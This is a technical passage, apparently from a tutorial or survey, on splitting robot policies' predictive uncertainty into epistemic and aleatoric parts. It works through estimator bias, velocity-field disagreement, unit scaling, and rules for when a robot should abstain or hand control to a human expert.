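The error is larger when a few plausible networks behave very differently from the rest. Zhang and Chen's general formula depends on the kurtosis of the means, which is high when rare extreme values contribute much of the variance. For example, suppose one plausible network in twenty reaches 10 cm to the side of the cup and the rest reach correctly. The true epistemic term is 4.75 cm², but there is a 77% chance that five randomly drawn networks all reach correctly, which gives an estimate of zero.

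Two things make small ensembles more useful than the table suggests. First, a chunk contains many numbers. If the networks' predictions differ independently and equally strongly in $d$ directions, averaging over those directions reduces the relative error to $\sqrt{2/(d(M-1))}$, which is 0.2 for two networks and 50 directions. But neighbouring actions usually have related errors, so a chunk of 350 numbers has far fewer than 350 independent directions. Second, a monitor uses the same networks for every observation. If two networks are unusually similar everywhere, all scores are too low by a similar factor, but so is a threshold set with those networks. The threshold can't correct for an error that differs between situations, such as when both networks predict the same wrong reach into the far corner.

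How to divide a fixed number of policy runs between draws and samples depends on how much compute each takes. Zhang and Chen derive the best division for the uncorrected estimator when all runs take the same compute. If half of the total variance is epistemic and the means are normal, their formula divides 1,000 runs into 100 draws with ten samples each. With the correction, the number of samples per draw can stay small as the total number of runs grows, so nearly all extra runs should go into new draws.

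Training 100 VLAs is too expensive, so an engineer may have only two or five networks. Drawing more samples from each network reduces the error in its mean but not the error from having so few networks. Randomly perturbing a trained network's weights can provide 100 draws without further training, but each draw adds another run of the policy to every prediction.

### Giving every draw the same noise

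A popular shortcut is to generate only one action chunk from each model draw, using the same starting noise for all of them. Lee and Har do this with their perturbed policies. *EMoE* (2025), a method for text-to-image models, does it with the model's internal experts, so that differences in starting noise don't show up as disagreement. With five draws, the shortcut takes five runs instead of 25, but it estimates a different quantity from the epistemic term.

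To see which, fix the observation and write the action as a function $a = f(\theta, z)$ of the weights $\theta$ and the noise $z$. The two are independent, as in the general framework of Guilhoto and colleagues. We can split the function into four parts:

$$f(\theta, z) = \mu + g(\theta) + h(z) + r(\theta, z) .$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean. The function $g(\theta)$ is how far the mean action of network $\theta$ lies from $\mu$, and $h(z)$ is how far the action for noise $z$, averaged over networks, lies from $\mu$. The remainder $r(\theta, z)$ is the interaction, which is non-zero when the same noise has different effects in different networks. The remainder averages to zero over $z$ for every $\theta$, and over $\theta$ for every $z$. The parts are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up:

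$$\operatorname{Var}(a) = V_\theta + V_z + V_{\theta z} .$$

The epistemic term is the variance of the networks' mean actions, which is $V_\theta$. The aleatoric term is everything else, $V_z + V_{\theta z}$.

If all networks receive the same noise, $h(z)$ is a constant and drops out of the variance across networks. What remains is the variance of $g(\theta) + r(\theta, z)$. Averaged over the noise, the product of $g$ and $r$ vanishes, so

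$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\operatorname{Var}_\theta(a \mid z)\big] = V_\theta + V_{\theta z} .$$

The shared-noise score is therefore the epistemic term plus the interaction. Adding it to the aleatoric term would count the interaction twice.

The example of two networks that pass the bottle on opposite sides when given the same noise can be written as $a = \theta z$, where the network $\theta$ and the noise $z$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Both networks have the same distribution of actions, so the epistemic term is 0, but the shared-noise score is 1. The table compares this case with three others.

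| Action | Epistemic term | Aleatoric term | Shared-noise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $\theta + z$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\theta z$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\theta + \theta z$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, the score of 2 is an average over the noise. A single run of each network gives 4 if $z = 1$ and 0 if $z = -1$. Zhu and Sudret (2020), in *Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models*, find the same dependence on the random seed in a simulator with output $X_1 + X_2 Z$, where $X_1$, $X_2$ and the internal noise $Z$ are all standard normal. $X_2$ has no effect on the output averaged over $Z$, but when $Z$ is fixed, it accounts for a share $Z^2/(1+Z^2)$ of the variance, which is 1% for $Z = 0.1$ and 80% for $Z = 2$.

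### How much the interaction matters for a flow-matching policy

The distribution of demonstrated actions fully determines the ideal velocity field in flow matching, so two perfectly trained policies would turn the same noise into the same action, unlike the networks in $a = \theta z$. Trained networks are never perfect, though, and near a choice between routes, a small difference between two networks is enough to send the same noise down different routes.

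Suppose one network passes the bottle on the left for 50% of noise arrays and another for 55%, and they choose the same side for 95% of the arrays. Their mean sideways movements are 0 and −1 cm. If these two networks are the whole posterior, the epistemic term is 0.25 cm². For the 5% of arrays on which they choose different sides, their actions are 20 cm apart and the variance is 100 cm². The shared-noise score is therefore 5 cm² on average, twenty times the epistemic term. Computed from a single noise array, the score has a 95% chance of being 0 and a 5% chance of being 100 cm².

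With $M \times K$ runs, an engineer can reduce the bias of $S^2$ from $(V_z + V_{\theta z})/K$ to $V_{\theta z}/K$ by using the same $K$ noise arrays for every draw. The average of $h(z)$ over these arrays is then the same for all draws, so it cancels when we compare their means. In the example with $K = 5$, the bias falls from 19.9 cm² to 0.95 cm². The engineer can estimate the remaining bias from the same runs and subtract it from $S^2$. To do this, she takes each action, subtracts the mean for its draw and the mean for its noise array, and adds back the overall mean. The sum of the squared results, divided by $(M-1)(K-1)$, estimates $V_{\theta z}$, and dividing this estimate by $K$ gives the amount to subtract.

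Some researchers deliberately count an interaction as epistemic. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020) train networks to predict quantiles of future reward. They compute the variance across networks at each quantile, then average these variances. The quantile level acts as the shared noise, but it has the same meaning in every network. In the example $a = \theta z$, both networks have the same quantiles, so this score is correctly zero.

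The quantile version can also detect disagreement that the epistemic term misses. For example, the two networks at the bottle have equal means and variances, but one always swerves by 10 cm while the other usually goes straight ahead. Their actions differ by 10 cm at every quantile, so Clements and colleagues' formulas give an epistemic part of 25 cm² and an aleatoric part of 75 cm², instead of 0 and 100 cm². For a policy that only produces samples, one could sort each network's sampled actions and compare them in order. This works for only one number at a time, because whole action chunks have no natural order.

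### Velocity-field disagreement

Römer and colleagues use a score called velocity-field disagreement, which compares the directions in which two flow-matching policies would move the same partly formed action chunk, rather than comparing finished actions.

The derivation starts from the mutual information between the action and the weights. This equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each draw's distribution of actions and the pooled distribution. The KL divergence $D(p \,\|\, q)$ is the average of $\ln(p/q)$ when actions come from $p$, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The pooled density is an average of the draws' densities $p_j$, and the divergence is convex in its second argument, so comparing $p_i$ with the average gives at most the average of the separate comparisons:

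$$I \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} D\Big(p_i \,\Big\|\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_j p_j\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} D(p_i \,\|\, p_j) .$$

For the three Gaussian draws in the far corner, the mutual information is about 0.42 nats and the bound is 1.33 nats. For Gaussians with equal variances, the bound is the epistemic term divided by the aleatoric term, here 0.667/0.5. The bound is not capped at $\ln M$, so it keeps growing as the networks move apart. It also measures disagreement relative to each network's own spread, so a 1 cm difference between two networks counts 100 times as much when each is precise to 1 mm as when each is precise to 1 cm.

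The next step expresses each pairwise divergence in terms of velocities. Let $s$ be the flow time, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished chunk, and let $x_s = (1-s)x_0 + s x_1$ be the point on the line between the noise $x_0$ and the chunk $x_1$. Both networks start from the same noise distribution, so their divergence is zero at $s = 0$. The divergence between the finished actions is therefore the integral of its rate of change. To get this rate, Römer and colleagues use the continuity equation, which states that probability moves with the velocity field without appearing or vanishing. Integrating by parts then gives

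$$\frac{d}{ds} D(p_s^1 \,\|\, p_s^2) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_s^1}\Big[\big(u_s^1(x) - u_s^2(x)\big)^{\!\top} \big(\nabla \ln p_s^1(x) - \nabla \ln p_s^2(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $u_s^1$ and $u_s^2$ are the two velocity fields and $p_s^1$ and $p_s^2$ are the densities of partly formed chunks at time $s$.

We don't know these densities, but we can replace their gradients with velocities. The ideal velocity at a point $x$ is the average of $x_1 - x_0$ over all pairs whose line passes through $x$ at time $s$. Since $x_0 = x - s(x_1 - x_0)$, the average starting noise of these pairs is $x - s\,u_s(x)$. For Gaussian noise, the gradient of the log density is minus this average divided by $1-s$:

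$$\nabla \ln p_s(x) = \frac{s\,u_s(x) - x}{1-s} .$$

When we subtract the gradients for the two networks, $x$ cancels and only the velocity difference remains, multiplied by $s/(1-s)$. This gives

$$D(p^1 \,\|\, p^2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_s^1}\big[\lVert u_s^1(x) - u_s^2(x)\rVert^2\big]\, ds .$$

Two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $\Delta$ apart provide a check on the integral. Their velocities differ by $\Delta(1-s)/(s^2\sigma^2 + (1-s)^2)$ at every point, and the integral equals $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which matches the standard formula for their divergence.

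### The score a robot can compute

The practical score replaces the ideal velocity fields with the learned ones and the integral with a sum over the policy's $T$ flow steps:

$$\text{VFD}(x_\text{obs}) = \frac{1}{M(M-1)\,T} \sum_{i \ne j}\; \sum_{\ell=0}^{T-1} \frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}_{x_0}\Big[\big\lVert v_i(x^{(i)}_{\ell}) - v_j(x^{(i)}_{\ell}) \big\rVert^2\Big], \qquad s_\ell = \ell/T .$$

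Here $v_i$ is the velocity field of network $i$ for the observation $x_\text{obs}$, and $x^{(i)}_\ell$ is the partly formed chunk after $\ell$ steps along that network's own path. For each pair of networks, the computation is as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of starting noise.
2. At each flow step of network $i$, evaluate the velocities of both networks at the same point.
3. Square the difference, multiply it by the weight, and add it to the score.
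4. Move the chunk along network $i$'s velocity and repeat.
5. Do the same along network $j$'s path, since the divergence isn't symmetric.

With ten steps, the weight is 0 at the start, 1 halfway through and 9 at the last step. It would be infinite at $s = 1$, but the policy never evaluates its velocity there.

During deployment, Römer and colleagues follow only the acting policy's path, which the robot has to compute anyway. In the version that needs the least compute, they compare velocities for one chunk at a single time late in the flow, $s = 0.8$. The score is then the squared velocity difference times a weight that is the same for every observation and so does not affect the ranking.

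A learned velocity field needn't obey the relation between velocity and density that the theorem's proof uses, so the score is not a guaranteed bound on anything. The score also depends on the number of solver steps it sums over. If both networks' actions are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the policy's units, the exact divergence is $50\Delta^2$ and the ten-step sum is about $39\Delta^2$. As the Gaussians get narrower, the exact value grows without limit, but the ten-step sum levels off at about $104\Delta^2$ and the twenty-step sum at about $448\Delta^2$. For very precise policies, the score therefore behaves like a squared distance between actions whose scale depends on the solver, so changing the number of steps requires a new threshold.

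Because the KL divergence compares whole distributions, it can detect disagreement between the two networks at the bottle even though their means and variances are equal. For the two networks that go left 50% and 55% of the time, the divergence is only 0.005 nats if their actions are otherwise the same, while the shared-noise score can reach 100 cm². Both properties are useful for an alarm, but velocity-field disagreement is not in cm², so it can't replace the epistemic term in the variance split or give an epistemic share of the total.

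### Metres, radians and the gripper

All of these scores combine numbers with different units. Lee and Har average the variance over three displacements, three rotations and the gripper command. Suppose displacements are in metres and the gripper command is −1 for open and +1 for closed. If one of five variants closes the gripper a step early, the variance of that command is 0.8. If the variants disagree about a displacement by a standard deviation of 1 cm, its variance is 0.0001. A harmless difference in timing would then add 8,000 times as much to the score as a disagreement about position that makes the robot miss a cup.

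Dividing each number by its standard deviation in the training data prevents the most extreme cases. Rotations can also be converted into distances. If a tool's tip is 10 cm from the wrist, a rotation error of 0.1 radians moves the tip by about 1 cm, so multiplying the rotation variance by $(10\text{ cm})^2$ gives a variance in cm². The gripper command has no such conversion. It makes sense to give it its own score and threshold, since closing at the wrong moment is a different fault from reaching to the wrong place.

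When a policy outputs joint angles, the same error can move the gripper by very different distances. An error of 0.01 radians moves it 8 mm if the joint is 80 cm away and 1 mm if the joint is 10 cm away. One of Lee and Har's baselines, which measures the entropy of sampled actions, therefore first converts joint angles into gripper positions. The same conversion works for the variance split if it is applied to every sampled action before computing means and variances. However, a score based only on positions ignores the gripper's opening and the wrist's orientation.

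Taking logarithms doesn't solve the problem. In the baseline that sums log variances, Römer and colleagues add $10^{-8}$ to each variance to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. A number on which all draws agree exactly then contributes about −18.4. If all draws agree on the gripper command at every step of a 50-step chunk, the gripper lowers the score by about 921, which can outweigh the arm's contribution.

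### Averaging over the chunk

In Römer and colleagues' simulated failure-detection runs with SmolVLA, the robot executes only the first 25 of 50 predicted actions before predicting again. If the variance grows in proportion to how far ahead the action lies, the 25 discarded actions contribute about three quarters of the chunk's average variance. Averaging over only the executed actions makes the score reflect what the robot is about to do. The variance of the later actions may still give an early warning, so it can be worth logging separately.

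Averaging over the chunk also hides brief disagreements. If the variance is 10 cm² for one action and zero for the other 49, the average is 0.2 cm². Taking the maximum would preserve the peak, but with two or three draws the maximum is often an estimation error. Averaging over short blocks of five or ten actions is a reasonable compromise. Bias corrections should be applied before taking the maximum, because noisy actions have a larger bias and would otherwise be selected too often.

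### Smoothing over time

Lee and Har average the last five scores before comparing the result with a threshold. These five scores cover 50 executed actions in simulation and 80 on the real robot, where each chunk has 16 actions.

Suppose the score is normally 1 and the threshold is 4. A single spike to 6 raises the five-score average to 2 and causes no alarm. If the score rises to 6 and stays there, the average is 2, 3, 4 and then 5, so it passes the threshold at the fourth high score. Smoothing therefore delays the alarm by three predictions, or 30 executed actions in simulation, which may be too long if the gripper is moving towards a glass bottle.

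Smoothing reduces errors that change from one prediction to the next. If the policy draws new noise for each prediction, averaging five shared-noise scores makes the result less dependent on any one noise array. But smoothing doesn't make up for having few networks. Lee and Har keep the same perturbed weights throughout an episode, so if none of the variants differs from the original policy in a way that reveals its epistemic uncertainty, the next five scores won't reflect that uncertainty either.

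## When uncertainty should stop the robot, and which part of it should

Given estimates of the two terms, the robot must decide whether to execute the predicted action or abstain. If the penalty for a miss is its squared distance and the penalty for abstaining is fixed, the total predictive variance is enough to decide, and splitting it doesn't help. The split matters when more than one action would work, or when the best alternative to acting depends on why the policy is uncertain.

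### The cost of acting and the cost of abstaining

Suppose that exactly one action $a$ is right in situation $x$. The robot doesn't have access to it, but the predictive distribution describes where it may lie. If the robot executes $c$, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-a)^2 \mid x, \mathcal{D}\big] = \operatorname{Var}(a \mid x, \mathcal{D}) + \big(c - \mathbb{E}[a \mid x, \mathcal{D}]\big)^2 .$$

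To get this, we write $c-a$ as the difference between $c$ and the mean plus the difference between the mean and $a$. When we square this sum, the cross term averages to zero. The mean is therefore the best action, and its expected loss is the total predictive variance, $V_\text{al} + V_\text{ep}$, as in the three-draw example. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* credits this result to Dawid (1998) and treats it as one case of a general recipe, in which we choose a loss and measure uncertainty by the expected loss of the best action.

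If abstaining always costs $\lambda$, the robot should abstain when

$$V_\text{al} + V_\text{ep} > \lambda .$$

The penalty $\lambda$ for stopping has the units of a squared error. Setting it to 3 cm² makes one stop as bad as missing by about 1.7 cm.

Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, prove that a rule of this form is optimal when the true variance $\sigma^2(x)$ of the outcome is known. The rule outputs the mean if $\sigma^2(x) \le \lambda$ and abstains otherwise. They also show that, compared with this rule, a wrong decision to act or abstain adds $|\sigma^2(x) - \lambda|$ to the expected loss. With $\lambda = 3$, abstaining at a variance of 2.9 adds only 0.1, while acting at a variance of 100 adds 97. Whenever the predictor acts, the squared distance between its mean and the true mean also adds to the loss. Averaged over the posterior,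 that squared distance is the epistemic term, so a robot has to add it to the aleatoric term before comparing the sum with $\lambda$.

A robot that relied only on an estimate of $\sigma^2(x)$ would be least reliable in the far corner of the table. Noskov, Fishkov and Panov (2023), in *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing*, point out that such an estimate can be badly wrong where there is little or no training data. They accept a prediction only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the variance is $\lambda$ or more. In the simplest version, which estimates the variance from the $N$ nearest training examples, the estimate must be below $\lambda(1 - z\sqrt{2/N})$, where $z$ is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. With $\lambda = 3$, the limit is 2.30 for 100 examples and 1.44 for 20. With five or fewer, the rule always abstains. Adding the epistemic term similarly makes the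 rule stricter where examples are scarce.

### When several actions are right

At the bottle, the total variance is 100 cm², so a robot with $\lambda = 3$ would stop there every time, although both routes are safe. This happens because the squared error is measured from a single action, as if only one were right. If we instead penalize the robot by its squared distance from the nearest valid route, passing on the left incurs almost no penalty, and the robot has no reason to stop. Stopping is right behind the frosted screen, where the same variance means the robot will probably miss.

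*RE-MOVE* (Chakraborty, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in robot navigation. Where recorded routes diverge, each direction is optimal for one of the routes, so the entropy of the policy's action is high even though the place is familiar. *RE-MOVE* therefore monitors only the mutual information between the action and the weights, and the robot asks a person for instructions when an algorithm detects a marked rise. What the policy observes also affected when the robot would ask. In a grid world with new obstacles, a policy that received a map of the whole grid already had high uncertainty at the start of its route, far from any obstacle, and would have asked much too early, so the researchers used a local view with the distance to the goal instead.

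### What happens after the robot abstains

A fixed cost $\lambda$ fits a robot that stops safely and leaves the task undone. If a helper takes over, the noise may still be there. Suppose calling the helper costs $r$, and the helper has learned exactly how the demonstrators act but sees only what the robot sees. The helper's expected squared error is then $V_\text{al}$. Acting costs $V_\text{al} + V_\text{ep}$ and referral costs $r + V_\text{al}$, so the aleatoric term cancels:

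| After the robot abstains | Cost of abstaining | Abstain when |
|---|---|---|
| The task ends safely | $\lambda$ | $V_\text{al} + V_\text{ep} > \lambda$ |
| A helper acts on the same observation | $r + V_\text{al}$ | $V_\text{ep} > r$ |
| A helper acts who can observe everything relevant | $r$ | $V_\text{al} + V_\text{ep} > r$ |

A person standing beside the table, who can see the stack of plates outside the camera's view, belongs in the last row. A remote operator watching the robot's own camera belongs in the middle one. (If the aleatoric spread consists of equally good routes, it isn't a cost in any row, and only disagreement between the networks can justify abstaining.)

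Whether the robot should abstain also depends on later visits. For example, two situations might each have a total variance of 4 cm², all aleatoric behind a frosted screen and all epistemic in the far corner. Each abstention carries a penalty of 3 and includes a demonstration, which halves the epistemic term on later visits. Under the rule for a single visit, the robot should abstain in both situations, since 4 is more than 3.

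Now suppose the robot will visit each situation ten times. If it requests a demonstration on the first $k$ visits and acts on the rest, the total cost is $3k + 4(10-k)$ behind the screen and $3k + 4(10-k)/2^k$ in the corner:

| Demonstrations requested | Frosted screen (4, 0) | Far corner (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 39 | 21 |
| 2 | 38 | 14 |
| 3 | 37 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 36 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 |

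Behind the screen, the robot should abstain on every visit, and demonstrations are useless. In the corner, it should request three demonstrations and then act. Under the single-visit rule, it would request only one, because that lowers the variance to 2, and its loss would be 21 instead of 12.5.

The split can even change the first decision. With $\lambda = 5$, the robot acts in both situations under the single-visit rule. Acting every time is still best behind the screen, where the total loss is 40. In the corner, asking for two demonstrations reduces the total loss from 40 to 18, so the robot should ask even though acting would give a lower loss on that one visit.

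These totals depend on the assumption that a demonstration halves the epistemic term. Keller and colleagues, who want robots to use uncertainty in this way, expect this term to shrink only with relevant demonstrations. One can check by comparing the score before and after several demonstrations of the same situation. If it hasn't fallen, either it is measuring something other than ignorance or the policy isn't learning from the new data, and more demonstrations of the same kind are unlikely to help.

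### Handing control to an expert

Researchers have used ensemble variance to decide when a robot should call for an expert since at least 2018, mainly during training. A cloned policy makes small errors that lead it into situations missing from the expert's demonstrations, where its errors get larger. The DAgger algorithm addresses this by letting the learner act part of the time, recording what the expert would have done in the situations it reaches, and retraining on the enlarged dataset. But the learner may damage something while it acts.

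Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, therefore let the learner act only if two conditions hold:

$$\lVert \bar a - a_\text{exp} \rVert^2 \le \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma^2_a \le \chi .$$

Here $\bar a$ is the ensemble's mean action, $a_\text{exp}$ is the expert's action and $\sigma^2_a$ is the variance across the ensemble. They call the condition on the distance the discrepancy rule and the condition on the variance the doubt rule. The discrepancy rule needs the expert's action at the moment of decision, so a robot working alone can apply only the doubt rule. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which presents a later method for dynamic systems, describes the expert in this scheme as supplying an action at every time step.

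Menda and colleagues defend the doubt rule on safety grounds, arguing that experts avoid dangerous states, so a state unlike those in the demonstrations is more likely to be near a dangerous one. Their pendulum experiment compared the two rules when both were tuned to let the learner act in equally large parts of the state space. The doubt rule let it act around familiar states, while the discrepancy rule also let it act wherever it happened to agree with the expert. Each of the ten networks output a single action and the expert was deterministic, so the variance across the ensemble was the epistemic term.

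The method assumes that the expert mostly acts in one way. If the policies can represent several ways of acting, the variance across networks becomes ambiguous. When each network contributes one sampled action, this variance estimates the total variance, and two equally good routes around the bottle add 100 cm² to it. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) demonstrates this with a toy task in which paths lead clockwise and anticlockwise around a circle. The variance among the policies was correctly low along each path and high far from both, but it was also high at the familiar point where the paths divide.

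Their alternative uses a diffusion policy's training loss. The policy generates an action chunk, the program adds noise to it, and the loss is the network's error in predicting that noise. Both paths around the circle give a low loss. The expert takes over when the loss exceeds a high quantile of the training-data losses for several steps in a row. Across simulated tasks with camera input, the loss predicted failed runs with a 42.7% higher F1 score than the variance of five diffusion policies (F1 combines the share of failures caught and the share of alarms that were right). The loss comes from a single set of weights, so it isn't the epistemic term, but it avoids the false alarm at the fork.

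In its robot experiments, *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) uses the ensemble method's name for a score computed without an ensemble. The score is the variance of three actions drawn from one diffusion policy, and the paper uses it to capture epistemic uncertainty. In the split over weights, this variance is aleatoric. When the human expert switched to a different strategy, the robot using this score asked only slightly more questions. This is expected because the score depends on the trained policy and the observation, neither of which changes with the expert's plans.

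Asking too often is also a problem. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) reports that in a driving simulator, a variance rule with a fixed threshold kept calling the expert at the same places after the learner had become competent there. The paper attributes this to the fixed threshold. A large aleatoric term would produce the same pattern, as in the frosted-screen column, where no number of demonstrations lowers the variance.

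Each call has a cost beyond the time the expert spends steering. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, define the burden on a supervisor as

$$B = C \cdot (L + I),$$

where $C$ is the number of handovers, $L$ is the time lost in switching to the human and back, and $I$ is the average length of an intervention. Suppose switching takes 20 time steps. Five interventions of 10 steps each give a burden of 150, while a single intervention of 50 steps gives 70. Their robot therefore takes control back only when its estimated risk of failure is well below the level that triggers a handover, which avoids rapid switching near the threshold.

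### Choosing a response

A robot can do more than act, call an expert or freeze:

| Response | When it fits | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Execute one route | Several routes are valid and the networks agree on them | A user's unstated preference for one of them |
| Slow down | A new observation or a person may arrive in time | A wrong target |
| Observe again | Blur or an obstruction hides a relevant detail | Missing demonstrations |
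| Become compliant | The position is slightly uncertain just before contact | Large errors, and objects that are sharp or fragile |
| Ask a question | Several actions fit the instruction, but the user wants one | A task that the policy can't perform |
| Hand over | The networks disagree and a helper knows more | Noise that the helper can't predict either |
| Stop | The robot can safely hold its position and nothing else fits | The task itself |

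To follow one route, the policy's successive predictions must be fairly consistent. If the policy draws new noise for each prediction, the gripper may start to pass the bottle on the left and then switch to the right. Choosing the sample closest to the unexecuted part of the previous action chunk reduces this risk.

A compliant arm yields when something pushes against it, so a peg that is 1 mm off can slide into its hole instead of jamming. Some earlier work has linked compliance to epistemic uncertainty. Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, mention work that adjusts a robot's compliance according to how well the demonstrations cover a situation.

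Whether two valid routes are a problem can depend on the instruction. If a user tells the robot to put a cup next to a plate, the demonstrations may show the cup on either side. The user may not care which side the robot picks, but if they do, a random choice will be wrong half the time. More demonstrations would not remove this uncertainty, but asking the user which side they want would, because the answer adds information that the observation lacked, as a second camera can.

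Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a system that separates such cases by looking at outcomes. It works as follows:

1. The policy proposes several action sequences.
2. A learned simulator predicts what each would lead to, and a vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words.
3. The same kind of model judges which descriptions match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option.
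4. A calibration step turns its probabilities into a set of plausible options, which contains the right one at a chosen rate.

If one action remains in the set, the robot executes it. If several remain, it asks the user a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over, and the person's corrections become training data for a small add-on to the policy. Separating questions from takeovers saves work, because answering a question takes the user a few seconds and a physical intervention takes much more effort. Without calibration, the model sometimes chose a faulty action when it should have rejected them all.

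Izzo and colleagues also give their robot three options, but it chooses one before it moves. They measure how far the embedding of the first image and the instruction lies from a mixture of three Gaussians, which they fit mainly to embeddings from successful runs. A small network turns the distance into a decision to act, think or abstain. If the decision is to think, the VLA's vision-language backbone describes the scene and suggests subgoals. The program adds this text to the instruction and computes the distance again. The robot acts if the new decision is to act and otherwise abstains.

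This distance measures familiarity, not the variance of actions, so it should be small for the familiar bottle. The three options don't correspond to the aleatoric and epistemic terms either. To train the network that chooses among them, Izzo and colleagues labelled successful runs "act" and failed runs "abstain", and made "think" examples by blending embeddings from the two groups.

On a real arm with unfamiliar objects added to the table, the robot succeeded in 15 of 30 runs, up from 11. It abstained in the other 15, of which 11 would have failed. Across all simulated tests, 641 of 682 abstentions prevented a failure. But abstaining leaves the task unfinished. When simulated objects were in unfamiliar positions, the robot running SmolVLA abstained in 119 of 120 runs. This cut the average run from about 160 seconds to about 5, but only one run succeeded, compared with none before.

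### A controller that matches the response to the fault

In *TRIAGE*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a robot responds to the wrong kind of uncertainty. A simulated arm had to lift a cube while its sensors became noisy, the cube doubled in weight, or both. Their controller computes two scores. The score they call aleatoric is the distance of the current observation from those recorded in normal operation, and the one they label epistemic is the error of five small networks that jointly predict how the observation will change after an action. The controller averages five sensor readings to get a cleaner observation when the aleatoric score is high, and reduces the action by 30% when the epistemic score is high.

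The success rates, in per cent of 1,000 runs, were:

| Response | No fault | Noisy sensors | Heavy cube | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 44.6 |
| Clean the observation at every step | 97.4 | 89.2 | 64.8 | 57.3 |
| Reduce the action at every step | 88.6 | 58.4 | 78.3 | 50.2 |
| Both responses if either score is high | 96.8 | 80.6 | 70.1 | 59.4 |
| Each response only for its own score | 99.6 | 94.2 | 84.2 | 80.4 |

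When the sensors were noisy, weakening the robot's actions made it fail more often than not responding. When the cube was heavy, cleaning the observation also led to more failures than not responding, as did applying both responses whenever either score was high. Using a single alarm to trigger a single response can therefore be worse than having no alarm.

The gain with noisy sensors is probably larger than a real robot would get. The simulator stores the noiseless state of the arm and cube, and the controller generates its five fresh readings from that state. A real robot would have only the noisy signal and would have to filter it.

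The two names also have different meanings here than in the variance split, because neither score is a variance of the policy's actions. If the cube lay in a far corner and the sensors worked perfectly, the "aleatoric" score would be high because the observation would be unusual. The controller would respond by averaging more readings of the cube's position, which it already had right, even though the policy needs more demonstrations. Anyone who adopts such a controller should choose the response based on what each score physically detects, whatever its label.

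### From actions to consequences

All the rules so far treat a centimetre of error as equally bad everywhere. But a 2 mm disagreement between networks near a knife may be more dangerous than a 3 cm disagreement in free space. Menda and colleagues similarly point out that a robot can tolerate less deviation from the expert as it approaches a wall. Hoque and colleagues add that familiar situations can also be dangerous. A robot may have many demonstrations of bringing a spoon to someone's mouth, but the movement still leaves little room for error.

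If we can put a price on errors in each direction, the abstention rule needs only a small change. Let $W$ be a matrix of prices for the situation, and let $\Sigma_\text{al}$ and $\Sigma_\text{ep}$ be the covariance matrices of the two parts. The expected cost of the best action is then

$$\operatorname{tr}(W\Sigma_\text{al}) + \operatorname{tr}(W\Sigma_\text{ep}),$$

which is still a sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Suppose a knife lies to the left of the gripper, so that sideways errors cost 100 per cm² and forward errors cost 1. A sideways standard deviation of 2 mm and a forward variance of 2 cm² give a cost of $100 \times 0.04 + 2 = 6$, and a robot with $\lambda = 3$ should abstain. In free space, where errors in both directions cost 0.1 per cm², variances of 10 cm² in each direction cost only 2, and the robot should continue.

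However, squared error poorly describes the risk near a hard edge. If the gripper's planned path passes 2 cm from the blade and its position has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the probability of contact is about 0.003%. Doubling the standard deviation raises this to 2.3%, more than 700 times as much, although the variance has only quadrupled. In such cases it is better to predict the consequence of each sampled action and average the consequences.

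Depeweg and colleagues apply the variance split directly to consequences. They use a learned simulator with uncertain weights $\theta$ to predict the cost $c_t$ at each time step, and then choose a policy that minimises

$$J = \sum_t \left( \mathbb{E}[c_t] + \sqrt{\beta^2 \operatorname{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[c_t \mid \theta]\big) + \gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\operatorname{Var}(c_t \mid \theta)\big]} \right).$$

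The weight $\beta$ sets the penalty on the epistemic part of a plan's cost variance, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty on the aleatoric part. With both weights equal to 1, a plan with a purely epistemic variance of 4 gets the same penalty, 2, as a plan with a purely aleatoric variance of 4. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the penalty rises to 4 for the epistemic plan and falls to 1 for the aleatoric one.

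Repetition is one reason to weight the two parts unequally. If a robot carries out a plan $n$ times, the variance of its average cost is $V_\text{ep} + V_\text{al}/n$, where the two terms are now the epistemic and aleatoric variances of the cost. Over 100 runs, the noisy plan's variance falls from 4 to 0.04 because random differences between runs average out. The other plan's variance stays at 4 because the same simulator error affects every run. When a robot holds a spoon near someone's mouth, even one bad run is unacceptable, so a low weight on the aleatoric part would be hard to justify.

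A robot without a simulator can learn to predict consequences from past runs. Hoque and colleagues train a network to estimate the probability that the current policy will complete the task, discounted for time, and define risk as one minus this estimate. Their robot hands over control if either the ensemble variance or the risk is high. The variance detects unfamiliar situations, where the risk estimate is unreliable because its network also lacks relevant data. The risk estimate detects familiar situations in which the policy tends to fail.

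### When stopping is dangerous

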